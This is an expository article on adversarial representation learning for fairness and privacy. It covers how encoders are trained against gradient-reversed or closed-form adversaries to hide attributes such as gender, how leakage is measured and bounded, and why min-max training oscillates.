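# Optimal and learned adversaries for removing information from neural representations

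## What does it mean to train a representation against an adversary?

Adversarial representation learning trains a neural network to keep the information needed for one task in its representation of an input and drop some other, specified information. The representation is the list of numbers that the network computes from the input before it predicts anything. The method adds a second model, the adversary, which predicts the unwanted information from this list, and trains the network so that the adversary predicts poorly. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on codes whose components are independent of one another, but their direct inspiration was more recent work on domain adaptation.

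Their first reason for removing information from a representation was fairness. An employer or lender may have to make decisions that do not depend on gender, and if a representation carries no trace of gender, no classifier built on it can use gender. One party can then clean the representation and leave the prediction to another. Their second reason was privacy, and in the same paper they remove text printed over photographs of faces. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* describes a more everyday case, in which the local part of a model computes a representation, censors it and sends only the result to the cloud. Domain adaptation differs from these uses because nothing in it is secret. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) start from labelled images of one kind (synthetic ones, say) and unlabelled images of another. They hide which kind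 an image belongs to, so that a classifier trained on the labelled images will also work on the unlabelled ones.

### Predicting income while hiding gender

A common test case is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996), which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Each record describes one person by 14 features, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose the prediction should not depend on gender.

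Deleting the gender column does not achieve this, because other columns still indicate gender. The relationship column, for example, has values such as "husband" and "wife". *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) warns that deleting every correlated column as well might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data. In *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021), a classifier given the raw data predicts gender with 85.0% accuracy.

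Men make up 66.9% of the people in Adult, so a program that always answers "male" is right 66.9% of the time without using the record. The accuracy of always guessing the most common value is called the chance level. Leakage is the amount by which a model's accuracy can exceed the chance level, here about 18 percentage points.

Accuracy can miss information, though. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) reports that in one portion of the data, 6,662 of 21,790 men (30.6%) and 1,179 of 10,771 women (10.9%) earned more than $50,000, so income carries a fair amount of information about gender. Yet men are the majority both above and below $50,000, so the best guess for someone who knows only a person's income is always "male", which scores exactly at chance. Training uses a more sensitive measure, a loss, which depends on the probabilities a model gives and not just on its final answers.

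An encoder turns a record $x$ into a representation $z$. A task predictor takes $z$ and gives a probability of high income, while the adversary takes the same $z$ and gives a probability for the sensitive attribute $s$, which is gender. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran this example in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, using a single-layer encoder whose output $z$ was a list of 128 numbers. Without an adversary, their network predicted income correctly for 82.3% of people, and the rates at which it predicted high income for men and for women differed by 19 percentage points.

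To test the representation after training, the experimenter freezes the encoder, discards the adversary and trains a new model to predict $s$ from $z$. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) calls this new model the attacker.

### The objective

Write $\theta$ for the encoder's weights, $\psi$ for the task predictor's and $\phi$ for the adversary's. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the average loss on income and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the average loss on gender. The adversary minimises its own loss,

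$$\min_{\phi} \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \phi),$$

while the encoder and task predictor minimise the task loss minus a weight $\lambda$ times the adversary's loss:

$$\min_{\theta, \psi} \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta, \psi) - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \phi).$$

Because $L_{\text{adv}}$ enters the second line with a minus sign, making it small is the same as making the whole expression large. The two lines therefore combine into one min-max problem:

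$$\min_{\theta, \psi} \max_{\phi} \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta, \psi) - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \phi).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much defeating the adversary counts relative to predicting income. When $\lambda$ is zero, the encoder is an ordinary income model. Edwards and Storkey point out that without the task loss, an encoder could defeat every adversary by giving everyone the same $z$, which would be useless. They also add a term that rewards reconstructing $x$ from $z$, for cases where someone will want to reuse the representation for other tasks.

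The encoder can raise the best adversary's loss only up to a limit. An adversary that ignores $z$ and predicts a 66.9% probability of male for everybody has a log loss (the usual loss for predicted probabilities) of about 0.635. The best adversary can always make the same prediction, so its loss on the same data never exceeds 0.635. If the encoder raises the best adversary's loss to this value, $z$ is useless to that adversary.

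The choice of training records for the adversary also affects which notion of fairness the model is pushed towards. Beutel and colleagues note that an adversary trained on people of all incomes pushes the model towards predicting high income equally often for men and women, while one trained only on high earners pushes it towards equal rates among people who really are high earners. They found that as few as 500 records with known gender had a clear effect in most cases.

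"Adversarial training" more often refers to a different technique with the same min-max form. Its inner maximization searches over small perturbations to a model's inputs or activations, and its outer minimization trains the model to behave well despite them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for instance, uses 16 gradient steps to find a bounded perturbation to a language model's activations, then trains the model to prefer harmless completions under that perturbation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares perturbations at the input embeddings with perturbations deeper in the network. An adversary used to hide gender only makes predictions from $z$, without perturbing anything, and the aim is to remove information rather than to keep behaviour stable.

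The min-max formula requires the best adversary against each successive encoder. When the adversary is a neural network, finding the best one is infeasible in practice. One can use an adversary that falls short of the best, or choose a family of models simple enough that the best member can be computed.

### An adversary trained by gradient steps

The first option makes the adversary a small neural network and trains it alongside the encoder. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient. But the adversary's weights should move to reduce the gender loss, while the encoder's should move to increase it. Edwards and Storkey alternate between updating the adversary on one batch of records and updating the other networks on the next. Ganin and Lempitsky update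 both at once by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. One training step goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns a batch of records into representations.
2. The task predictor takes each $z$ and produces the income loss. The reversal layer passes $z$ on unchanged to the adversary, which produces the gender loss.
3. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients from the output back towards the input, carries the gender loss back through the adversary. The adversary's weights move so as to lower that loss.
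4. When the gradient reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$.
5. The encoder receives the income gradient plus this reversed gender gradient, and its weights move against the sum.

With $\mu$ for the size of the step, the encoder's update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu \left( \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta} \right),$$

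and the other two networks follow ordinary gradient descent on their own losses. Take a single encoder weight with an income gradient of 0.1 and a gender gradient of −0.3, so that raising the weight would make gender easier to predict. With $\lambda = 1$ the encoder's gradient is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the weight goes down. Without the reversal it would be 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The weight would go up, and the encoder would end up helping the adversary.

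The gradient reversal layer has no weights of its own and takes a few lines of code, which probably explains much of its popularity. It is still widely used. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) presents it as the typical way to remove speakers' demographic attributes from speech representations, and *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses it to reduce gender information in a model that scores job candidates. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the sensitive attribute changes from one training task to the next, and gradient reversal avoids having to fit a separate adversary for each task.

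The layer does not provide the best adversary. After each step the adversary takes, the encoder changes, so the adversary's weights are fitted to a representation the encoder no longer produces. An adversary learned this way is generally some way from its optimum. Edwards and Storkey call it "unrealistic" to expect otherwise, and joint training also has a reputation for instability.

### An adversary solved to its optimum

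The second option starts from linear regression. We code gender as a number, say 1 for men and 0 for women, and predict it with a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$. The best weights minimize the total squared error. This error is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so it is lowest wherever its slope is zero. Setting the slope to zero gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve directly. Faouzi and Colliot (2023) remark in *Classic machine learning methods* that few machine-learning problems have a closed-form solution like this. Logistic regression, the more natural choice for a yes-or-no attribute, has none, which is one reason to treat gender as a number here.

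Plain linear regression can produce huge positive and negative weights when some of the numbers in $z$ nearly duplicate one another. These weights may cancel on the training data but give wild predictions on other data. The ridge penalty discourages large weights by adding the sum of the squared weights, times a chosen constant, to the error. The solution still has a closed formula.

Ridge regression on $z$ is still linear, so it can miss simple patterns. For example, a representation might consist of one number, with all women near 0, half the men at −2 and the other half at +2. The best straight line through these points is flat, so a linear adversary does no better than guessing, although the pattern would be obvious in a plot.

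A kernel gets around this. It is a function that takes two representations and returns a number for how similar they are. A popular choice is the radial basis function, or Gaussian, kernel

$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $\sigma = 1$, two identical representations have similarity 1, two at distance 1 have about 0.61, and two at distance 3 have about 0.01. Kernel ridge regression predicts a new person's gender by a weighted sum of that person's similarities to everyone in the training data. In the example, a newcomer at 0.1 is close to the women and far from the men, and the prediction comes out right. The model is linear in the similarities, so the closed formula survives, while as a function of $z$ it can bend. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026)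 calls the method a bridge between linear and nonlinear regression. If the kernel is simply the product of the two representations, number by number and summed, the result is ordinary ridge regression again, as *Kernel Ridge Regression Inference* (2023) notes.

Sadeghi and colleagues use this model as the adversary and keep a deep network as the encoder. At each step, they compute representations for a batch of records, solve kernel ridge regression for gender exactly on that batch, and calculate how the resulting loss would change with each encoder weight. They then update the encoder and solve for a new adversary on the next batch. They treat the task predictor the same way, so only the encoder learns by gradient descent. This adversary is optimal only for the current batch and among the functions that the chosen kernel and penalty allow. Its loss doesn't show how well a model outside that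 class could predict gender. They therefore call it a "proxy" for the real adversary and test the frozen encoder with newly trained neural networks.

### When the adversary fails

Such tests can reveal information that the adversary missed during training. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the race of their authors, on data balanced so that chance accuracy for predicting race was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the learned adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, so the removal appeared complete. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%.

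Six points above chance is a modest leak, but the adversary's own score showed none. Solving the adversary exactly would rule out one explanation, that gradient training had not reached the adversary's best performance. But both learned and exactly solved adversaries can fail while the information remains, if they are too weak to find it. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) cautions that a representation censored against a weak adversary may still leak information to a strong one, and a ridge regression can be a weak adversary even when solved exactly.

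## What does an adversary's failure prove?

If an adversary predicts gender well from $z$, then $z$ contains information about gender. An adversary's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, as Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiment showed.

To see how far a failure can mislead, fix the encoder and imagine testing adversaries on the whole population. The Bayes-optimal adversary is the best possible predictor of $s$ from $z$, with no limit on its form. For every value of $z$, it gives the true proportion of men among people with that value. The class-optimal adversary is the best one within a stated class, such as linear functions or networks of a given size. It has fewer functions to choose from, so its loss is at least as high. An adversary from the same class that gradient steps have only partly trained can do no better than the best of its class. Therefore

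$$L_{\text{Bayes}} \;\le\; L_{\text{class}} \;\le\; L_{\text{partly trained}}.$$

A higher loss looks like less leakage, so a weak adversary always errs in the same direction, towards reporting too little.

Suppose an encoder turns every record into a low, middle or high value. Men receive these values with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and women with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Men and women are equally common. A low value suggests a man, a high value suggests a woman, and a middle value is equally likely to come from either. Three adversaries would score as follows.

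| Adversary | Probability of "man" at low, middle, high | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 71%, 50%, 29% | 0.627 | 65% |
| No limit on its form, but partly trained | 60%, 50%, 40% | 0.647 | 65% |
| Best of those that only test for the middle value | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 50% |

The partly trained adversary already makes the right guesses but with too little confidence, so more training would improve its loss but not its accuracy. The restricted adversary can only check whether a value is the middle one. Since 30% of men and 30% of women have that value, no amount of training can make this adversary do better than chance.

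### Three gaps between the score and the truth

In practice nobody can test on the whole population. Write $L(f)$ for the loss of an adversary $f$ in the population, $\hat{L}(f)$ for its average loss on the available records, $\mathcal{F}$ for the adversary class and $a$ for the adversary that training produced. The difference between the loss an experimenter observes and the Bayes-optimal loss splits into three parts:

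$$\hat{L}(a) - L_{\text{Bayes}} = \underbrace{\hat{L}(a) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{L}(f)}_{\text{optimisation gap}} + \underbrace{\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{L}(f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f)}_{\text{sampling gap}} + \underbrace{\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f) - L_{\text{Bayes}}}_{\text{class gap}}.$$

The optimisation gap is the leakage an adversary misses because it did not reach the best function in its class. This gap probably accounts for much of the leak in the tweet experiment, because the attacker's class of functions was no richer than the adversary's.

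The class gap is leakage that no adversary in the class can detect. In the table, the restricted adversary has a class gap of 0.693 − 0.627 = 0.066 and no optimisation gap.

The sampling gap is the difference between leakage on the available records and leakage in the population, and it can be positive or negative. In a sample of ten men and ten women, the counts might be 4, 3 and 3 for the men and 3, 3 and 4 for the women. The best possible accuracy on these twenty people is 55%, compared with 65% in the population. A flexible adversary can have the opposite effect by memorising the records it learns from, which makes leakage look higher than it is. Adversarial training can make leakage look lower, because the encoder learns from the same records and may learn to hide gender on them in particular.

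Solving an adversary exactly closes the optimisation gap but leaves the other two open, because the adversary is still limited to its class and to the records used to solve it.

An adversary that is optimal within a restricted class can still be further from the truth than a partly trained adversary from a broader class, as in the table. Sadeghi and colleagues answer that kernel ridge regression need not be the narrower class, since it can be stronger than the shallow neural networks common in this work. That may well be right for a given kernel and network, but it is a claim about the class gap, and solving the regression exactly does not establish it.

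### From one adversary to every later classifier

Someone who releases a representation usually cares more about what other people will do with $z$ than about an adversary's loss. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells representations to a company that makes predictions. The buyer may be indifferent to fairness or may want to discriminate. The paper's method, LAFTR, relies on a proof that one optimal adversary covers both kinds of buyer.

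The proof concerns the demographic parity gap of a yes-or-no classifier $g$, which is the difference between the rates at which it says yes to men and to women. Write $P_0$ for probabilities among men and $P_1$ for probabilities among women. The gap is

$$\Delta(g) = \left| P_0(g = 1) - P_1(g = 1) \right|.$$

The adversary $h$ answers 0 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and it tries to maximise

$$A(h) = P_0(h = 0) + P_1(h = 1) - 1.$$

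$A(h)$ is the accuracy of adversary $h$ on men plus its accuracy on women, minus 1. Blind guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. By the theorem, if $h^*$ is the optimal adversary, then $A(h^*) \ge \Delta(g)$ for every classifier $g$ that takes $z$ as input.

The proof turns the classifier into an adversary. Suppose $g$ says yes more often to men. Let $h$ guess "man" whenever $g$ says yes and "woman" whenever $g$ says no. Its accuracy on men is $P_0(g=1)$ and its accuracy on women is $1 - P_1(g=1)$, so

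$$A(h) = P_0(g=1) + 1 - P_1(g=1) - 1 = \Delta(g).$$

If $g$ favours women, swap the two guesses. Either way some adversary scores exactly $\Delta(g)$, and the optimal adversary scores at least as much.

If the optimal adversary's objective is 0.05, no classifier built on $z$ can give men and women positive predictions at rates more than five percentage points apart, regardless of its task or who trained it. Madras and colleagues prove a similar bound for equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups, but there the adversary must also receive the task's true label.

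All of this requires $h^*$ to be optimal among a set of functions that includes $g$ and its reversal. A weaker adversary gives a bound that is too low, and Madras and colleagues warn that the owner will then underestimate how unfair a hostile buyer can be.

The adversary must also optimise the right quantity. Edwards and Storkey's adversary minimises log loss, which averages over everyone and so gives the larger group more weight. Madras and colleagues construct a case in which 95% of people belong to one group and $z$ is a single bit. The bit is 1 for 3.2% of the majority and 40% of the minority, so a classifier that predicts yes whenever it is 1 has a parity gap of 36.8 points. But most people with a 1 still belong to the majority, so an adversary that minimises log loss guesses "majority" for everyone, and its guesses don't differ between the groups. Its loss still falls from about 0.199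 without $z$ to 0.167 with it, so an experimenter who watched the loss instead of the accuracy would notice the leak.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) point out in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that looking only at an adversary's loss is also risky. An adversary that always gives the correct answer a probability of 51% has a log loss of 0.673, close to the 0.693 of guessing on balanced groups, but its accuracy is 100%. Such an adversary would soon become more confident with further training if its weights can grow freely, so the risk arises when training stops early or when a penalty, such as the ridge penalty, keeps the weights small.

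The theorem is about the population, but an adversary's objective is computed from a sample. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters on three datasets, including Adult. LAFTR and three other methods met a chosen limit on the parity gap on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

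One method sets aside a tenth of the training records and trains an encoder, then an adversary, on the rest. It measures the adversary's parity gap on the records set aside and computes an upper bound on this gap that should hold with 90% confidence. If the bound exceeds the user's limit, the method returns no encoder. It doesn't try another, because repeated tests on the same records would eventually let a bad encoder through by luck. Over 20 training sets per setting, the method kept the gap within the user's limit at least 90% of the time.

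This addresses the sampling gap. The optimisation gap and the class gap remain because the guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, which Luo and colleagues approximate with a separate model trained by gradient steps.

### Statistical distance

The largest value that $A(h)$ can reach is the statistical distance between the two groups' representations, also known as the total variation distance. When $z$ takes separate values, with probability $p_0(z)$ among men and $p_1(z)$ among women, the distance is

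$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_z \left| p_0(z) - p_1(z) \right|.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

$D$ also fixes the accuracy of the best attacker. Suppose the groups are equally large and an attacker guesses "woman" when $z$ falls in some set $W$ and "man" otherwise. Half the people are men, and the attacker is right about a fraction $1 - P_0(W)$ of them. The other half are women, and the attacker is right about a fraction $P_1(W)$. The accuracy is

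$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - P_0(W)\right) + \frac{1}{2} P_1(W) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(P_1(W) - P_0(W)\right).$$

The best choice of $W$ contains every value that is more common among women than among men. The difference in the last bracket is then $D$, so the best accuracy is $(1 + D)/2$. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) states the equivalent result for groups of any size, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each group.

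For the three-valued representation,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(|0.5 - 0.2| + |0.3 - 0.3| + |0.2 - 0.5|\right) = 0.3,$$

and the best attacker scores $(1 + 0.3)/2 = 65\%$, as in the table. Now suppose the owner had relied on the adversary that only tests for the middle value. It scores 50%, so the removal of gender looks complete. A bank that buys the representation and approves everyone with a low value then approves 50% of men and 20% of women. The groups are 30 points apart, which is the most that $D = 0.3$ allows. The bank need not be trying to discriminate, since low values might simply go with repayment.

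Even $D = 0$ does not guarantee every kind of fairness. Suppose half of men and half of women would repay a loan. Let $z$ be "yes" for men who would repay and women who would not, and "no" for everybody else. Half of each group has a "yes", so $z$ on its own does not reveal gender. But a lender who approves every "yes" approves all the men who would repay and none of the women who would. Shen and colleagues show that such cases depend on $z$ being a poor predictor of the outcome. In this example, a "yes" leaves the chance of repayment at one half. When the groups' representations are close and $z$ also predicts the outcome well, they can bound these other kinds of unfairness.

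$D$ is easy to calculate with three values and known probabilities, but hard to calculate with a representation of 128 continuous numbers and a finite sample. Shen and colleagues describe minimising it directly as impractical. Some methods restrict the encoder so that they can compute or bound $D$, but most researchers have to rely on adversaries from a limited class.

### What an exact solver guarantees

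Sadeghi and colleagues offer a theorem in favour of solving the adversary exactly. For an encoder with weights $\theta$, let $J_s(\theta)$ be the loss of the class-optimal adversary and $J_y(\theta)$ the loss of the best task predictor in its own class. With exact solvers, the encoder minimises

$$(1 - \lambda) J_y(\theta) - \lambda J_s(\theta), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Partly trained models have losses at least as high as $J_s$ and $J_y$, so an encoder trained with them minimises a different expression. One encoder dominates another if its adversary loss is strictly higher and its task loss strictly lower, so it hides more and predicts better. Theorem 2 states that, when both encoders are compared on the exact losses, one trained with inexact solvers never dominates one trained with exact solvers, whatever value of $\lambda$ each used.

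No encoder can have both a lower $J_y$ and a higher $J_s$ than the exact solution, because the expression above would then be smaller at that encoder than at its minimum.

This argument doesn't depend on how the rival encoder was trained. No encoder of any kind can dominate a global minimum, so the theorem is less specific to inexact solvers than it first appears. It also doesn't imply that the exact encoder is better. For example, the inexact one may predict income more accurately but leak more, in which case neither dominates. The theorem assumes that training finds the encoder's global minimum, but Sadeghi and colleagues list their own method as reaching local optima. Solving the adversary exactly does not, in principle, make it easier to search over a deep encoder's weights.

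The more serious limit for a claim of removal is that $J_s$ is an average over training records and covers only the chosen adversary class. If that class consists of tests for the middle value, the three-valued representation achieves the highest possible $J_s$ and no other encoder can dominate it, but an attacker outside the class still scores 65%.

### When a guarantee for a class is enough

A guarantee against a family of models is enough if every model later applied to $z$ belongs to that family. Ravfogel and colleagues call a representation "guarded" against a family if the best model in it predicts the attribute hardly better than a model that ignores $z$. The proof of the LAFTR bound still works for a limited family if the family contains every later classifier and its reversal, which gives the opposite answers. Linear classifiers meet this condition because changing the sign of all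 the weights reverses the answers.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove a reassuring bound for yes-or-no classifiers. Suppose men and women are equally common and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 51% accuracy. Then, for any other task, a linear classifier's rates of positive predictions for men and women can differ by at most two percentage points. This holds even if a neural network could recover gender, as long as only linear classifiers are used.

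But "linear" must mean the same thing for the adversary and the user. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing attributes with a linear formula, therefore defines guardedness for a class of predictors and a class of losses. Its linear version covers losses that are convex (bowl-shaped) in the prediction, such as squared error and log loss. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same in every group.

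In the earlier one-number representation, all women are near 0, half the men are at −2 and half are at +2. Both averages are 0, so linear regression cannot improve on a constant prediction. But a classifier that accepts everyone above 1 accepts half the men and no women, a parity gap of 50 points. This classifier is linear except for its final yes-or-no step, so a ridge adversary's failure doesn't guarantee protection against every classifier that people call linear. The averages may also be equal only on the records used to compute the formula, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes.

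A linear classifier with more than two possible answers can also reveal an attribute that logistic regression fails to predict. Suppose four equal clusters of people lie one in each quarter of a plane, with men at the upper right and lower left and women in the other two quarters. Logistic regression can do no better than give everyone a 50% probability of being a man. But a linear classifier with four possible answers can identify which quarter a person is in, and the quarter determines their gender.

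Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They represented the texts with the language model BERT and applied a linear projection trained to defeat a linear adversary. Afterwards, linear models predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the majority. But they could deliberately construct classifiers with four to eight possible answers whose predictions let a second linear model recover gender perfectly. In the experiments with two possible answers, classifiers trained normally to predict profession leaked much less information about gender than ones built to reveal it.

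Such a chain can be nonlinear as a whole even though each step is linear. The nonlinearity doesn't matter if the adversary is Bayes-optimal, because no processing of $z$ can add information about $s$. If the adversary comes from a limited class, processing $z$ can make information about $s$ recoverable that the class couldn't recover before, so the class has to cover all processing of $z$ up to its last use.

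A company could arrange this by keeping $z$ inside its own system and using it only for a single yes-or-no decision by a linear classifier, but not after selling or publishing $z$. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that later users may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to hide it, which makes it hard for auditors and regulators to certify such data as fair.

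## Why is training a learned adversary unstable?

The encoder and the adversary both keep changing during training, so each is always slightly out of date with the other. Small enough steps reduce a loss when a single model is minimising it, but if a second model is maximising the same loss, even very small steps can cycle without converging.

### A game with two numbers

Suppose the representation is a single number, and the encoder places all men at $+t$ and all women at $-t$. The adversary multiplies this number by a weight $w$ and guesses "man" if the result is positive. The adversary chooses $w$ to maximise the score $t \times w$, and the encoder chooses $t$ to minimise it. At $t = 0$ everyone has the same representation, so gender cannot be recovered. Gender is equally easy to recover at $t = 1$ and $t = -1$, but the adversary needs a positive $w$ at $t = 1$ and a negative $w$ at $t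 = -1$.

The slope of $tw$ is $w$ in the direction of $t$ and $t$ in the direction of $w$. If both sides update at once with step size $\eta$, then

$$t \leftarrow t - \eta w, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta t.$$

If training starts at $t = w = 1$ with a step size of 0.1, then after eight steps $t$ is about −0.02 and the encoder has almost solved the problem. But the adversary's weight $w$ has grown to 1.47, and it keeps pushing $t$ down. After 24 steps $t$ is about −1.59, so the representation separates men and women more widely than at the start, and $w$ has only just turned negative. The movement then repeats in the other direction.

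The circles also widen. Squaring and adding the two updates gives

$$(t - \eta w)^2 + (w + \eta t)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(t^2 + w^2),$$

so each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1.01, and 100 steps multiply the distance by about 1.64. Smaller steps only slow this down. With a step size of 0.01, the distance still grows by 5% over 1,000 steps. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, prove that no schedule of non-negative step sizes converges on this game, even if the two sides use different ones.

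Alternating updates, in which the adversary responds to the encoder's new $t$ instead of the old one, stop the growth. From the same start, the distance stays between 95% and 100% of its initial value indefinitely, so the pair keeps circling and never converges. Gradient reversal updates both sides at once. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) counts the lack of alternating steps as an advantage, but in this game simultaneous updates make the circle widen.

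Recent theory supports the practical preference for alternating steps. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) study games like this one in which each side's choices have limits. If the solution lies inside those limits, the error after $T$ alternating steps shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, whereas the known rate for simultaneous steps is $1/\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 steps, these rates give errors of 1/10,000 and 1/100, up to constants. But the result applies to the average of all the positions visited, and the average of $t$ can be close to zero even while $t$ itself keeps circling zero. For a deep encoder, averaging the weights from different steps need not give a useful network.

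### What a penalty contributes

Subtracting a ridge penalty of $w^2/2$ from the adversary's score changes the score's slope in $w$ to $t - w$, so each step shrinks $w$ by a tenth before adding the new contribution from $t$. The leftover weight that used to push $t$ past zero therefore decays, and the same simultaneous steps now reduce the distance to about 0.009 of its starting value.

The penalised adversary also has an exact solution. For any $t$, the best weight is $w = t$, so the encoder's update becomes $t \leftarrow t - 0.1t = 0.9t$. After 100 steps, $t$ is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003.

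| Adversary's update | Penalty | Distance after 100 encoder steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, simultaneous | None | 1.64 |
| One gradient step, alternating | None | 0.95 to 1, circling |
| One gradient step, simultaneous | $w^2/2$ | 0.009 |
| Exact solution | $w^2/2$ | 0.00003 |

The penalty alone turns divergence into convergence, and exact solving then speeds up the convergence. On a logarithmic scale, the penalty accounts for a little under half of the total improvement.

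Exact solving helps much less without a penalty, because the best $w$ is infinite whenever $t$ is not zero. If we limit $w$ to the range from −1 to 1, the exact adversary always uses one of the ends, and the encoder moves towards zero in steps of 0.1, then oscillates within 0.1 of it. A very weak penalty is worse. With $0.01 \times w^2/2$, the best weight is $100t$, so an encoder at $t = 1$ jumps to −9 on its first step. To avoid such blow-ups at a step size of 0.1, the exact adversary needs a penalty of at least $0.05 \times w^2/2$, and the gradient-trained one needs twice that.

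Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the rotation to gradient training and say that closed-form solutions remove it. But their experiments compare kernel ridge regression, solved exactly, with small neural networks trained by gradient steps, so the solver, the type of model and the ridge penalty all change at once. Training the same ridge adversary by gradient steps would show how much of the stability comes from solving it exactly. The ridge penalty may not explain all of the rest, because squared error is also curved in the adversary's weights and has a similar damping effect.

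Theory does support accuracy in its own right, though. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) consider an encoder that takes ordinary gradient steps against an adversary whose score is always within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. They prove that the encoder approaches a point where the best adversary's score is nearly flat, up to an error proportional to $\epsilon$, rather than getting stuck in a cycle. The theorem requires no penalty, but it requires a smooth objective with bounded slopes, which the unlimited $tw$ game lacks. A flat point may also be a poor local solution.

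### Adversaries that are too slow or too confident

In the two-number game, the adversary always lags behind the encoder. When $t$ crosses zero, $w$ still has the sign that suited the old $t$, and the encoder gains by moving the information to where the adversary doesn't yet detect it. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) names unequal learning speeds between the task predictor and the adversary as a common cause of poor privacy.

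Some convergence proofs assume that the adversary never lags behind the encoder. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), on fair recommendation systems, states that adversarial training converges to a representation independent of the sensitive attribute given the user's interaction. The proof derives this by substituting the optimal adversary for the trained one, so it identifies the best encoder only against an optimal adversary.

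Training the adversary for longer creates the opposite problem. The encoder gets the weakest training signal when gender is easiest to predict. Let $p$ be the probability the adversary assigns to a person's true gender. Under log loss, the gradient that flows back from the adversary's output is proportional to $1 - p$, which falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$.

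Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, analysed this effect in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator makes images and an adversary tries to tell them from real ones. When the real and generated images occupy separate regions, a perfect adversary exists, and its output can be constant around both. They prove that the generator's gradient then shrinks to zero as the adversary approaches perfection. To measure this, they trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it and trained a new adversary from scratch. The adversary sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had fallen by up to five orders of magnitude.

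The same thing can happen with men's and women's representations, particularly early in training, when the encoder has hidden little. An exact solver doesn't avoid it. With men at $+t$ and women at $-t$, least squares without a penalty predicts gender perfectly at $t = 1$ and also at $t = 0.001$. Its loss is zero in both cases, so the encoder gets no gradient at all. With a ridge penalty of 0.01, the adversary's best penalised loss is

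$$\frac{0.01}{t^2 + 0.01},$$

which is about 0.01 at $t = 1$, 0.5 at $t = 0.1$ and 1 at $t = 0$. Now there is a slope for the encoder to follow, although it is shallow at $t = 1$. Here again the penalty is what makes the exact adversary useful for training.

A common remedy for a gradient-trained adversary is to swap the labels, so that the encoder minimises the adversary's loss on the wrong gender instead of maximising its loss on the true one. The gradient from the adversary's output is then proportional to $p$, which is large when the adversary is confident. But Arjovsky and Bottou found that these gradients grew and became noisier as the adversary improved, and that the resulting updates made the images noticeably worse. They suggest adding noise to the adversary's inputs so that the two groups overlap. However, if the noise is present only during training, releasing the clean $z$ may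 reveal more than the adversary could detect.

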